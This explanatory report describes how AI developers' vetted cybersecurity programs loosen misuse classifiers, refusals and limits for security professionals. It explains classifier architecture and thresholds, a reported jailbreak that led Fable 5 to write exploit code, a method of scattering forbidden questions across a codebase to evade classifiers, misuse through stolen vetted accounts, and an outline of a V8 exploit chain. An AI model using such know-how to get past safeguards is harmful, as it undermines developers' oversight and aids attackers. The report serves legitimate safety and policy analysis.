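# How AI developers loosen cybersecurity safeguards for vetted users

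## Why security requests are blocked and where a vetted tier can intervene

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the companies behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, block much hacking-related work by default. Each also runs a program that relaxes some of the blocks for security professionals once it has checked their identity and purpose. OpenAI's is called Daybreak, Anthropic's the Cyber Verification Program (CVP) and Google's the Fairwind Program. Approval gives a user a vetted tier, meaning a level of access with its own safeguard settings. Any one thing the developer can change for such a user is a lever, and there are five:

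- the misuse classifier, an automated system separate from the model that screens requests, answers or the model's internal activity and can block them;
- the model served, which may be a version with different training or a different configuration;
- the permissions set by the operator, the business that builds on the model;
- enforcement of the usage policy, meaning what the developer does about breaches of its rules, from warnings to account bans;
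- usage limits, which cap how much work an account can do.

### Dual use

Defenders routinely break into their own systems. *Penetration testing* is an authorized attempt to get into a system, and a *red team* is a group that plays the attacker for the organization it protects. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) points out that the security profession long ago accepted such offensive practice as a way to predict attacks. A great deal of defensive work therefore looks exactly like an attack to anyone who doesn't know whose system it is.

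An administrator who runs a web server might ask a model for a test that shows whether a software flaw made public last week affects that server. Comparing version numbers often misleads, because many Linux distributions repair an old version without changing its number. A more reliable test sends the server the same malformed input that an attacker would send and records the reaction. Such a test is a proof of concept, a minimal exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) that shows the flaw is real. Someone looking for vulnerable servers to rob needs the same code and would ask for it in the same words. The two people differ in whether they own the server, which an attacker can easily lie about.

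OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives an even plainer case of a dual-use request, one that serves defenders and attackers alike: "find vulnerabilities in my code" can be the start of a patch or the start of a break-in. Bayes' rule shows how little a filter can do with such a sentence:

odds(attacker | text) = odds(attacker) × P(text | attacker) / P(text | defender)

If attackers and defenders are equally likely to write a request, reading it doesn't change the odds that the user is an attacker. Attackers are much more likely than defenders to ask for help stealing somebody's credentials, so a filter works well there. An identity check lowers the odds before any request arrives. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* described OpenAI's changes of April 2026 in similar terms, as a move from restricting what models can do towards verifying who gets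 the most sensitive capabilities. The odds never reach zero, since thieves can take over an approved account. OpenAI has required hardware security keys for individual Daybreak accounts since September.

Without an identity check, a developer has to set one threshold for everybody. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* calls it a major challenge to make safeguards both strong and precise enough when the same skills can be used to help or to destroy. A classifier tuned to catch nearly every harmful request also blocks some that are probably harmless, and these are its safety margin. Anthropic has accepted a wide margin. According to its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the safeguards on its generally available models block most cyber work.

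### One request, layer by layer

The administrator's request must pass several separate safeguards, which fail in different ways. This arrangement is common in the industry. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), for example, lists model training, safeguards at the time of use, and later monitoring with account enforcement as distinct mitigations, alongside trusted access.

The usage policy, the developer's rules on permitted use, applies whether or not any software checks it. On its Daybreak help page, OpenAI prohibits "cyber abuse", which covers dual-use activity carried out with malicious intent, without proper authorization or beyond the authorization granted. The administrator may test this server but would breach the policy by running the same test on a neighbor's. This prohibition is a clause in the terms, so the user sees no refusal on the screen. A developer could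 intervene here by changing what it permits, but vetted tiers change this less than one might expect. Under Anthropic's help article on the CVP, *Cyber Verification Program*, the Usage Policy applies in full at every tier, and denial-of-service attacks, extortion and any request with stated malicious intent remain forbidden. Permission does widen in one respect, because a security firm that wants to run the server test for a client can apply for a separate approval on top of its tier.

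The misuse classifier is the next safeguard that can block a request. Anthropic lets anyone look for vulnerabilities in their own source code, but an October 2026 version of its *Cyber Verification Program* warns that classifiers may interrupt malware analysis or exploit validation. The server test is the kind of work they may interrupt. The user typically sees a safety message instead of an answer, or is interrupted partway through the work. For vetted users, a developer can loosen the classifier for some kinds of work or switch it off.

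An approved tester can still meet the same blocks as before if nobody has turned on the reduced refusals. OpenAI leaves them off by default, so an administrator has to enable Daybreak for the user or project. In the Codex app, OpenAI's coding tool, the user then also has to switch it on for the request. Anthropic's larger customers likewise have to assign the program to a role or workspace. Both companies warn that some legitimate work will be blocked even when everything is switched on.

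A developer can also send a flagged request to a less capable model instead of refusing it, which is called fallback. The user still gets an answer, perhaps with a notice of the substitution, but its quality is lower. For example, they might get a general checklist when they asked for a working test. A vetted tier can change the routing rule so that flagged requests stay on the stronger model.

Even when a request passes the filters, the model can still decline it because of its own training. The user sees this trained refusal as an ordinary reply, often with an offer of something safer. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) shows that removing the surrounding safeguards may not remove the refusal. The company asked for a tool that bypasses the prompts of Keychain, Apple's password store, and decrypts Chrome's cookies. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model,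 began its reply with "I can't provide code" both with the safeguards on and for a vetted user without them. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a less-refusing variant (a version trained to decline fewer security requests), gave an answer.

Instead of serving vetted users a separate model variant, a developer may be able to adjust more finely what a single model refuses. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT‑6 Astra* reports that the company trained an adjustable refusal boundary into that model, which it can make more conservative for users flagged as potentially high risk. OpenAI describes adjusting it only toward more refusal, but this still means one model can refuse different things to different people. Operators can also influence refusals through the system prompt, the standing instructions they give the model. For example, a company can state there that its users test only machines they own. The model may comply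 more readily as a result, while a separate classifier with a fixed threshold may still block the requests.

A model that complies with a request can still be wrong. The worst outcome for the administrator is a faulty test that reports a vulnerable server as safe, and this failure is harder to notice than a refusal. A vetted tier can reduce the risk by offering a more capable model, which is why Anthropic includes its Mythos models, the line it first withheld from general release, in every CVP tier. However, a model that refuses less does not always perform better. On an internal OpenAI test of finding and reporting flaws, GPT-5.6-Cyber scored below GPT-5.6 Sol, which refuses more. OpenAI attributes the lower score to shorter, less detailed reports. Daybreak also makes some users choose between fewer refusals and a newer model. Its lower tier, Blue, reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol but leaves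 the newer GPT-6.2 Astra under standard safeguards, which only the higher tier, Red, loosens.

Usage limits mainly affect large security jobs, such as work on a thousand servers rather than one. When the allowance runs out, the user sees a notice saying so. On Anthropic's Max and Ultra subscriptions, for example, Mythos models and the related Fable models can together use up to half of the weekly limit, after which the user pays for credits or changes model. A vetted tier can help by providing a larger allowance.

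Account review comes last, possibly after the test has run. An automated flag prompts a human to review the logs, and a refusal takes the form of a warning, narrower access or a ban. A vetted tier can change enforcement at this stage, because logs that would look like an intrusion from an anonymous account may show assigned work by a registered testing firm. Vetting can also increase scrutiny. Anthropic requires data retention from CVP members unless they hold an exemption, and by default it requires human review of automated flags. Amazon's cloud service Bedrock does not yet support that review, so Anthropic offers the CVP there only to organizations with an exemption.

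### Three factors

Three of these obstacles decide whether a single permitted request gets a useful answer:

P(useful answer) = P(passes the classifier) × P(model complies) × P(answer is correct)

Each probability is conditional on the request passing the previous step, so they can be multiplied even if the steps are not independent. The formula accounts for fallback to a weaker model as a lower probability of a correct answer. It does not include the usage policy, usage limits or account review, which determine whether the user may send the request, how many more they can send, and whether their account stays open.

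The benefit of relaxing one layer depends on how much the remaining layers let through. Suppose, hypothetically, that the classifier passes 40% of a certain kind of request, the model complies with 90% of those, and 70% of its answers are correct. The user gets a useful answer 25% of the time, and removing the classifier raises that to 63%. If the model complied only 2% of the time, removing the classifier would raise the rate from 0.56% to 1.4%. The success rate grows two and a half times in both cases, but a defender would notice only the first increase.

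OpenAI's figures resemble the second case. On a set of advanced requests, such as chaining exploits and bypassing authentication, removing the system-level guardrails raised GPT-5.6 Sol's completion rate (the share of requests a model carries out instead of declining) from 1.5% to 2.0%. GPT-5.6-Cyber's rate was 95.0%. These figures are weak evidence about milder work like the administrator's test, where the model may comply and the classifier may be what blocks the request.

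The formula also understates how much blocking affects long jobs. An agent, a model that works through a task in many steps, may send a hundred requests in one assessment. If each request passes the classifier with probability 0.99, independently of the others, the probability that the whole run finishes without a block is 0.99^100, or about 37%. Independence is a crude assumption, since blocks probably cluster on the sensitive steps, but a low block rate per request can still stop a large share of real projects.

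### The programs in 2026

The programs grew up within ten months, and the developers reached for different levers at different times.

- February 5: OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber, a pilot that tied access for higher-risk security work to identity and trust. Researchers who needed more permissive models could ask to join an invitation-only program.
- April 7: Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, in which the lever was the model itself. As Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access*, reported, the company gave Claude Mythos Preview to a group of large firms and roughly 40 further organizations, and had no plans to release it generally because of its hacking ability.
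- April: Anthropic also began the CVP, at first with a single level of access. Anthropic's *Real time cyber safeguards on Claude* describes that version as a free program for its Opus and Sonnet models, meant to keep interruptions of legitimate dual-use work to a minimum.
- April 14: OpenAI added tiers to Trusted Access and gave the highest one a more permissive variant, GPT-5.4-Cyber. Some partners had complained that earlier models refused dual-use questions. By June, according to OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber*, there were three levels: GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards, the same model with "more precise" ones, and GPT-5.5-Cyber for offensive testing.
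- August 10: OpenAI reorganized vetted access into Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Blue removed the system-level guardrails from GPT-5.6 Sol, and Red supplied GPT-5.6-Cyber. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* reported that many defenders were meeting high refusal rates across frontier models at the time.
- October 6: Anthropic divided the CVP into three tiers. Defense Access, open to individuals, covers work such as validating vulnerabilities, and the administrator's server test would belong there. Red Team Access covers penetration testing and exploit development by organizations. Specialized Access is for testing critical systems such as power grids; Anthropic reviews applicants together with the US government and is moving Glasswing members into this tier.
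- November 5: OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to selected Red customers, who need a separate approval for it. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* presents it as a model trained to stay within the scope that researchers set. According to Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, researchers had used it to develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown.

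Google took the same approach with a specialized model. On July 21, Google DeepMind (2026) announced a limited pilot of 3.5 Flash Cyber, a small and comparatively cheap model for finding and patching flaws. The Fairwind Program followed on September 2. Google offered governments and trusted partners the successor model, Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, and CodeMender, a tool that writes and checks repairs (Flynn, 2026, *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*). The program also requires background checks on applicants and allows only their internal security teams to have access (Google DeepMind, *Fairwind Program*).

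On October 1 Google announced its new frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon. Zorz (2026), in *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws*, and Kovacs (2026), in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*, reported that vetted defenders would get it without cyber guardrails. That could mean that Google switched off the classifiers, served a model with fewer trained refusals, or did both. The difference matters because Daybreak Blue came without system-level guardrails, and its model still declined 98% of OpenAI's advanced test requests.

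## Published designs of misuse classifiers and their settings for vetted users

A company that offers vetted users a model without guardrails may have made its misuse classifier less sensitive, set it to allow certain kinds of work, or switched it off. These changes differ considerably in what they allow a defender, or someone who has stolen a defender's account, to do. Anthropic has published enough about its classifiers to show where each change would take effect.

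### The two-stage classifier

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes a cyber classifier modeled on a system from research on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the original system, built at Anthropic to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards.

A cheap probe screens all traffic. A language model works through text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and for each token its layers compute long lists of numbers called activations. The model normally uses these once and discards them. A *linear probe* multiplies them by learned weights, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

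p(harmful) = σ(w · a + b)

Here a stands for the activations, w and b are the weights and a constant learned in training, and σ is a function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The probe adds almost no computation because the model has already computed a. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the probe takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token for an open model with 27 billion parameters. Even a small separate language model used as a classifier takes about 8 billion.

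A single odd word can produce a high score, so the researchers trained the probe on averages over 16 tokens. Each training example has one label for the whole exchange, but the probe must score the exchange while the model is still generating its answer. A harmful exchange and a harmless one may begin identically. For example, a session that ends in an attack may start with ordinary code reading. The researchers therefore gave most weight in training to the tokens that the probe scored as most likely to be harmful, so that it could score a shared opening as harmless without penalty.

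When the probe's score passes a first threshold, the system sends the exchange to a second classifier, which is itself a language model. It examines the answer together with the request. Anthropic's earlier classifiers had examined the two separately, and attackers exploited this by scattering a forbidden question across several functions in a codebase and asking the model to reassemble it. The final score combines both stages:

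z = 0.55 × z(probe) + 0.45 × z(classifier)

Each z is on a log-odds scale, where zero means even odds and a positive number means harm is more likely than not. For example, if the probe gave an invented score of 2 and the classifier −4, the total would be −0.7, and a threshold of zero would let the exchange through. The probe's score still counts because its mistakes overlap less with the second classifier's than two ordinary classifiers' mistakes do with each other.

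Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* explains that the system can tolerate many false alarms from the probe because they lead to a closer look, not a refusal. In a test on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage, and the full system flagged 0.05%. OpenAI has used a similar cascade for biology, but its first stage only detects the topic.

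These rates are for the weapons classifier and can't be applied to security work. Even when the overall refusal rate is very low, a few users can have many of their requests refused. The researchers set their test thresholds to produce a refusal rate of 0.1% on WildChat, a collection of ordinary chatbot conversations. If one request in a thousand concerned security and the classifier blocked half of those, it would block only 0.05% of all traffic, but a penetration tester, whose requests are nearly all about security, would find it unusable.

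For the cyber version, Anthropic trained the classifiers on harmful security exchanges and then repeatedly added attacks from automated red-teamers. It weighted the training data towards long agentic tasks because these can enable large-scale abuse. Security professionals also increasingly use this format in their work.

### What happens to a flagged request

On Anthropic's Fable models, a flagged request about offensive security usually goes to the older Claude Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the Claude apps rerun the request on Opus, show a notice and label the answer with the model that wrote it. The conversation then stays on Opus. A user who switches back to Fable may trigger the safeguard again, because the flagged message is still in the conversation.

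Companies that connect their own software to Claude through the API have to set up fallback to a weaker model themselves. Until they do, a flagged request stops. Users of the apps can turn off automatic switching. A flag then pauses the conversation, and they can edit the message or send it to a weaker model by hand. Like Fable, Opus 5 has fallback in Anthropic's own apps, which send flagged Opus 5 requests to Opus 4.8, according to SecurityWeek.

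Fallback removes the ability that the safeguards exist to restrict. Mythos 5 has the same underlying model as Fable 5, and on ExploitBench, a test of building exploits for Chrome's JavaScript engine, Anthropic counted 132 complete exploits by Mythos 5 and 2 by Opus 4.8. Rerouting requests to Opus 4.8 therefore greatly hinders attackers, but also defenders who need a difficult exploit to prove that a flaw is serious. The rerouted request must also pass Opus's own safeguards. If they block it too, the user can reword it or apply to the CVP.

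The checks cover everything the model reads, including files, search results and memory, so they could block people who are investigating attacks. If an analyst uploads a log full of an intruder's commands and types only "what happened here?", the log alone could trigger the block.

### Four categories and a safety margin

In a post on Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic sorted security work into four categories according to how much it offers attackers compared with defenders.

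| Category | Examples | Default treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware; command-and-control servers, which direct hacked machines; evading antivirus software | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing; exploit development; privilege escalation, which turns limited access into full control | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to known good users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems; finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction |
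| Benign use | Secure coding; log analysis; patch management | Allow, with some blocks by mistake |

Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly use some of the prohibited techniques, such as evading detection, but blocks these techniques because they can do great harm and often appear in real attacks. Vetting is most useful for high-risk dual use, the category that would normally include the server test from the previous section.

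Anthropic treats the search for new flaws as high-risk if other widely available models couldn't find the flaw, and as low-risk otherwise. The boundary therefore moves whenever a competitor releases a better model. It is also hard to apply to a single request, because "check this file for flaws" reads the same whether the file contains a beginner's mistake or a flaw only a top expert would notice.

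Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company made the safety margin for Fable 5 much larger than at any earlier launch, knowing that this would frustrate users. The margin can cover benign work. For example, Anthropic's classifiers may interrupt malware analysis, including taking malware apart to see how it works, a task the company lists as benign.

The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks. Many jailbreaks get a user only slightly past the classifier's boundary, and if the margin is wide, requests just past the boundary are probably still harmless. A case in June tested this reasoning. Amazon researchers found prompts that led Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, once, to write code demonstrating an exploit. The US government then imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic suspended both models for everyone. Anthropic tested weaker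 models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and these models found the same flaws. Every model it tested could also write the exploit code.

By Anthropic's account, the technique had given access only to routine defensive work inside the margin. Although Anthropic considered this gap minor, it trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. The company admitted that the new version flags harmless coding and debugging more often, which affects ordinary programmers. The width of a margin evidently depends on what governments will tolerate as well as on what the classifier can distinguish.

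### Source code and compiled programs

Opus 5, released in July, has a more selective rule. Anyone may use it to look for flaws in source code, the text that programmers write, but it still blocks the same search in compiled programs, or *binaries*, which consist of the machine code a computer runs. Most commercial vendors ship only the binary. Anthropic reasons that developers routinely check source code to write secure software, whereas searching binaries is more often an offensive technique.

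A person who has a program's source code is more likely to be one of its developers, so whether a user submits source code or a binary provides evidence that the wording of the request lacks. This evidence is imperfect. Attackers can download the source code of any open-source project, or run a decompiler to turn a binary into rough source code before asking. A hospital that wants to check a device it bought may have only the binary, and Anthropic concedes that some people have innocent reasons to search binaries.

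The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz remarked in *Claude Opus 5* that the rule favors companies that share only compiled binaries, because outsiders can't use the model to search their products for flaws, while anyone can use it on an open-source project. The rule is probably still good for open-source maintainers on balance, since they can run the search themselves and fix what they find, but they have to do so before attackers find the same flaws.

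The rule required no identity check, so it also helped hobbyists and small companies that would never apply to a vetted program. Anthropic extended it to Fable 5.1 in September, with a wider safety margin because that model is more skilled. A defender who works on binaries must still seek special access. OpenAI had already included this work in its program for vetted users, and *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) lists reverse engineering of binaries among the permitted tasks.

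### Three ways to loosen a classifier

An invented example helps distinguish the changes that a vetted tier can make. Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 to 100, and a request scoring 70 is as likely to be harmful as not. The developer blocks every request scoring 30 or higher, so the range from 30 to 70 is the safety margin.

Moving the threshold to 70 would remove the margin. An approved analyst whose malware questions score 50 could then get answers, but a tester whose exploit request scores 90 would still be blocked. The change would also let through a disguised request for ransomware that scored 60, because the threshold applies only to the score, not to the type of work.

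The developer can also *change the action attached to a category*. The classifier still sorts requests the same way, but the developer logs high-risk dual-use requests from vetted users instead of blocking them. The exploit request scoring 90 goes through, while a request correctly classed as ransomware is still blocked. This depends on how well the classifier separates the categories. If it misclassifies a red team's harmless test program as malware, the request is blocked even though the team is approved.

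A developer can also change how a classifier responds to every category at once. According to *Section 3*, an outside summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, triggering a classifier did not block exchanges on that model because Anthropic had limited its release to trusted defenders. The classifier could still detect what it would have blocked elsewhere.

*Switching the classifier off* ends all its blocks, both wrong and correct. Users see no difference between this and leaving it on without blocking, but the developer gets no flags to review unless another monitoring system supplies them.

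### What the vetted tiers unblock

Until September 2026 the CVP had a single level of access, which most likely changed the classifier's action for one category. According to Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, approval lifted blocks on dual-use work but not on prohibited use. Anthropic's approval email of September 2, *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), told a customer that the company would no longer block basic penetration testing, red teaming and bug bounty work by default. Command-and-control servers, mass theft of data and ransomware remained blocked. A classifier must therefore have kept checking approved customers' requests to separate dual-use work from prohibited use.

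The three tiers that followed in October are harder to match to a mechanism, because Anthropic has variously described the program as removing blocks, giving "reduced safeguards" and offering "reduced blocking classifiers".

None of these phrases identifies a setting, and Anthropic writes in its current help article only that the program "adjusts the safeguards" according to tier. The last column of this table is therefore inferred.

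| Tier | Work it unblocks | Likely change to the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Malware analysis, incident response, building detection rules, confirming that reported flaws are real | A narrower safety margin, and a changed action for validating exploits |
| Red Team Access | Authorized penetration testing, imitating known attackers, building offensive tools and exploits | A changed action for most high-risk dual use |
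| Specialized Access | Penetration testing of critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques | A changed action for the rest of high-risk dual use, and perhaps for some prohibited use |

The tiers seem to divide the high-risk category between them. Anthropic lists security assessments of industrial control systems and payment networks in that category, and Specialized Access covers power grids and transfers between banks. Most defenders don't need Specialized Access, and Anthropic notes that even an operator of critical infrastructure usually belongs in Defense Access.

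The new structure permits less than the old one for some testers. The customer approved in September could do basic penetration testing under the old single level. The new Defense Access tier doesn't list that work, and an organization on Anthropic's Team plan can't hold a higher tier. To test systems with the newest models, such an organization would have to get an Enterprise or API account and qualify for Red Team Access. Existing members keep their old terms on the models they already use.

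Red Team Access may allow more than the single level did. A team that imitates a known hacking group often needs a command-and-control server, which the September email listed as blocked. Anthropic's October list of activities banned in every tier doesn't include such servers, though the list gives only examples. Classifiers may still block permitted work by approved users in every tier, so Anthropic has evidently not switched them off.

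OpenAI's descriptions changed more sharply. In May, OpenAI promised vetted users "lower classifier-based refusals" while its safeguards continued to block credential theft, malware deployment and the exploitation of other people's systems. That wording could describe either a different classifier threshold or a different response to flagged requests in some categories. A mid-year help page offered "more precise safeguards", which is no more specific. By August, OpenAI was saying that Daybreak Blue "removes those guardrails", meaning the system-level safeguards that screen security requests.

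The August announcement also describes Blue as having safeguards "tailored to authorized defensive security work". Both statements can be true if OpenAI stopped the classifiers from blocking but kept its identity checks, account monitoring and the model's trained refusals. Whether the classifiers still run in the background affects how quickly the company could notice a stolen account.

### Setting the threshold

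One classifier setting can't suit both the public and vetted users, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose the public sends 10,000 security requests, of which 100 are harmful. A strict setting that blocks 99% of harmful requests and 10% of legitimate ones would block 99 harmful requests and 990 legitimate ones. If only 1 in 10,000 requests from vetted users is harmful, the same setting would block about 1,000 legitimate requests for each harmful one.

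A looser setting might catch 80% of harmful requests and wrongly block 1% of legitimate ones.

| Users and setting | Harmful requests stopped | Legitimate requests stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Public, strict | 99 | 990 |
| Public, loose | 80 | 99 |
| Vetted, strict | 0.99 | 1,000 |
| Vetted, loose | 0.80 | 100 |

For the public, the strict setting stops 19 more harmful requests than the loose one but wrongly blocks 891 more harmless ones, or about 47 for each additional harmful request stopped. For vetted users, that ratio rises to about 4,700. A developer could reasonably use the strict setting for the public and the loose one for vetted users.

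The general rule follows from comparing two expected costs. Let π be the share of requests that are harmful. For a particular text, let L be the likelihood ratio, meaning how many times as common the text is among harmful requests as among legitimate ones. Bayes' rule, as in the previous section, then gives:

odds(harmful | text) = L × π / (1 − π)

Blocking is a mistake if the request is legitimate, and allowing it is a mistake if the request is harmful. The developer should therefore block when P(harmful | text) × (cost of a miss) is greater than P(legitimate | text) × (cost of a wrong block). Dividing and substituting the odds gives:

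block when L > (cost of a wrong block / cost of a miss) × (1 − π) / π

Suppose that missing a harmful request is 1,000 times as bad as wrongly blocking a legitimate one. For the public, with π at 1 in 100, the threshold is 99/1,000, or about 0.1, so the developer should block even a text that is nearly ten times as common among legitimate requests as among harmful ones. This low threshold is the safety margin, and it can be quite rational. For vetted users, with π at 1 in 10,000, the threshold rises to about 10, so the developer should block only texts that are at least ten times as common among harmful requests as among legitimate ones.

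Defenders and attackers might be equally likely to ask for an exploit to test a patch. That request would have an L of 1, so the rule would block it for the public and allow it for vetted users. A request for ransomware with a payment demand might have an L of 1,000, so the rule would block it for both groups. The CVP's single level separated requests in roughly this way. The formula also gives a reason to treat power grids separately, since a miss there could do far more harm than a miss on an ordinary web server.

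### When a vetted account is stolen or dishonest

The weakest assumption in the calculation above is that a missed harmful request does as much damage from an ordinary account as from a vetted one. Someone who gets into a vetted account may find a stronger model, fewer safeguards and permission to work on more dangerous tasks, so each harmful request can do more damage. If the damage were 100 times greater, the threshold for vetted users would fall from about 10 to about 0.1, the same as for the public.

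The share of harmful requests may also be higher than the vetting suggests, because attackers have the most reason to steal the accounts with the fewest blocks or lie to get them. However, a wrong block does more harm when it interrupts a professional during an incident than when it annoys a curious hobbyist. Weighing the harm from misuse against the harm from wrong blocks requires estimates of both, which are hard to measure. The objection is still a reason to avoid giving every approved user the loosest setting and to apply stricter checks to those who receive it.

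It also makes the difference between logging and switching off more important. A thief is likely to send many harmful requests from an account, so the developer can weigh them together. Suppose that 1 vetted account in 10,000 is controlled by a thief, and that each of its requests has an L of 3. One such request doesn't justify a block under the original costs. Three multiply the odds by 27, which is enough if the requests count as independent evidence. They usually won't be fully independent, since an honest red team also sends suspicious requests in long runs. A human should therefore probably review the account before anyone closes it. A classifier that logs without blocking would give that reviewer the scores and let the red team keep working in the meantime.

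## Published designs of separately trained and separately configured models

To help vetted users with requests that the model itself declines, a developer has to move the model's *refusal boundary*, the line between requests it carries out and requests it declines. OpenAI does this mainly by training separate variants of its models for security work. Anthropic instead serves one model in two configurations, Claude Fable 5 with cyber safeguards and Claude Mythos 5 with them lifted.

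### How training sets the boundary

A model trained only to predict text would complete an exploit as readily as any other text, and it learns to refuse in later training. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company uses reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training makes the kinds of attempts that score well more likely. OpenAI also trains its models to refuse tasks that its safety policy disallows. It began safety training specific to cybersecurity with GPT-5.2, according to its *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026). Since GPT-5.5, it has added simulated agent tasks based on real security-related traffic to teach models to act safely as well as answer safely.

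A simplified calculation shows where the boundary ends up. Suppose an attempt scores +1 for carrying out an allowed task, −9 for carrying out a disallowed one and 0 for declining. If a share p of the training requests that resemble a given request are disallowed, complying earns on average:

(1 − p) × 1 − p × 9 = 1 − 10p

Training therefore favors complying when p is below 10% and declining when it is above. Suppose the policy for the public disallows 80% of requests to run an exploit against a live server. Complying with these requests earns −7 on average, so the model learns to decline all of them, including the 20% that the policy allows.

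To make a variant that refuses less, the developer continues training under a different policy. If the new policy disallows only 5% of the live-server requests, complying earns +0.5 on average, so the model learns to comply. Rewriting the policy for chosen kinds of work is much more precise than keeping the old policy and shrinking the penalty. The penalty would have to fall from 9 to below 0.25, and the model would then also comply with every other kind of request of which up to 80% are disallowed.

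Real training is less precise, because a model generalizes from its examples to requests that merely resemble them. OpenAI's biology training for GPT-6 Astra is an example. The score for handling the most severe requests safely rose from 0.943 for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.998 for Astra, while the score for not refusing harmless requests fell from 0.989 to 0.978. If these scores are shares of requests, the share of harmless requests refused doubled from 1.1% to 2.2%.

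The resulting boundary is part of the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. Every copy of the model therefore has it, and a developer can't simply delete it like a rule in a filter. For biology, OpenAI trains refusals separately from its classifiers so that the two don't fail on the same requests. This is sensible protection against attackers, but a defender whose work is blocked by both safeguards needs the developer to loosen both.

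A permissive variant also applies the same refusal boundary to every request from an account once the developer has checked who the user is and granted access. According to OpenAI's *Daybreak Red* documentation, an approved customer gets the variant just by requesting a model called gpt-daybreak-red-latest, which OpenAI provides only to accounts with separate approval. The name is an alias for whichever security model OpenAI currently assigns to it, so the refusal boundary can change without the customer changing anything.

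### Variants trained mainly to refuse less

GPT-5.4-Cyber, released in April 2026, is only partly an example of this design. OpenAI said it had a lower refusal boundary for legitimate security work, but was also fine-tuned for "additional cyber capabilities" such as reverse engineering binaries. That could mean the fine-tuning added skills GPT-5.4 lacked, or that it made the model stop refusing tasks GPT-5.4 could already do. A malware analyst wouldn't notice the difference, but it matters for judging risk. A new skill makes a stolen account more dangerous, while permission to use an existing skill may not if the thief could have got the same help elsewhere.

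OpenAI was clearer about the first GPT-5.5-Cyber in May. It said it had trained the model primarily to be more permissive, didn't intend a significant increase in capability, and didn't expect the model to beat GPT-5.5 on every security test. It recommended ordinary GPT-5.5 with vetted access for most teams.

In an example from the announcement, GPT-5.5 with vetted access wrote an exploit for a published flaw in React, a widely used web framework, and set up a vulnerable practice server to run it on. When the user asked to test the exploit on a live address, the model declined and offered to plan a check of systems the user owned. GPT-5.5-Cyber built a tool for attacking live targets, but ran it only against the practice server in the published example. A penetration tester's work usually begins with live targets, so the variant allowed work that classifier settings had not.

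A model trained to be more permissive still refuses some requests. GPT-5.5-Cyber refused the Keychain request that GPT-5.6-Cyber later answered, and OpenAI acknowledged that security researchers had run into persistent refusals from the earlier model. OpenAI updated GPT-5.5-Cyber in June. Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) quoted the company's description of the new version as "more permissive and more capable", with deeper analysis of large codebases. Within seven weeks, OpenAI had gone from a variant that differed mainly in what it was permitted to do to one that was also more skilled.

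### Variants trained for permission and skill

OpenAI built GPT-5.6-Cyber on GPT-5.6 Sol in August. The company trained it from the start both to decline fewer high-risk dual-use requests and to do better at specialized tasks, such as finding zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's maker) and chaining several exploits together.

Work on V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, illustrates that chaining flaws together takes skill as well as permission. OpenAI's researchers used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find a flaw in V8's compiler, which skipped a safety check when converting values to whole numbers, so an undefined value could become an unexpectedly large number. If a program used that number as a position in an array, the compiler might wrongly treat it as within range and leave out the usual check. An attacker could then read or overwrite neighboring memory. V8 confines such damage to a restricted area,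 and escaping it generally takes a second flaw, which the model also found. Google fixed the compiler flaw after OpenAI reported it.

A model that agreed to help but found only the first flaw would have left the researchers with half a chain. However, OpenAI didn't report giving GPT-5.6 Sol the same assignment, so we can't tell from this case how much the extra training contributed. Nor can we tell from a testimonial by Jared Atkinson, technology chief of the security firm SpecterOps. He said the model with the extra training finished in under a day work that earlier models had failed to resolve over weeks of intermittent effort, and he credited both better reasoning and fewer refusals.

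GPT-6 Cyber followed in November. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026) describes it as a version of GPT-6 Astra, the first model OpenAI placed at its Critical level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, a model at that level can find unknown flaws and develop exploits across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Cyber to find flaws, confirm that they are exploitable, and stay in scope.

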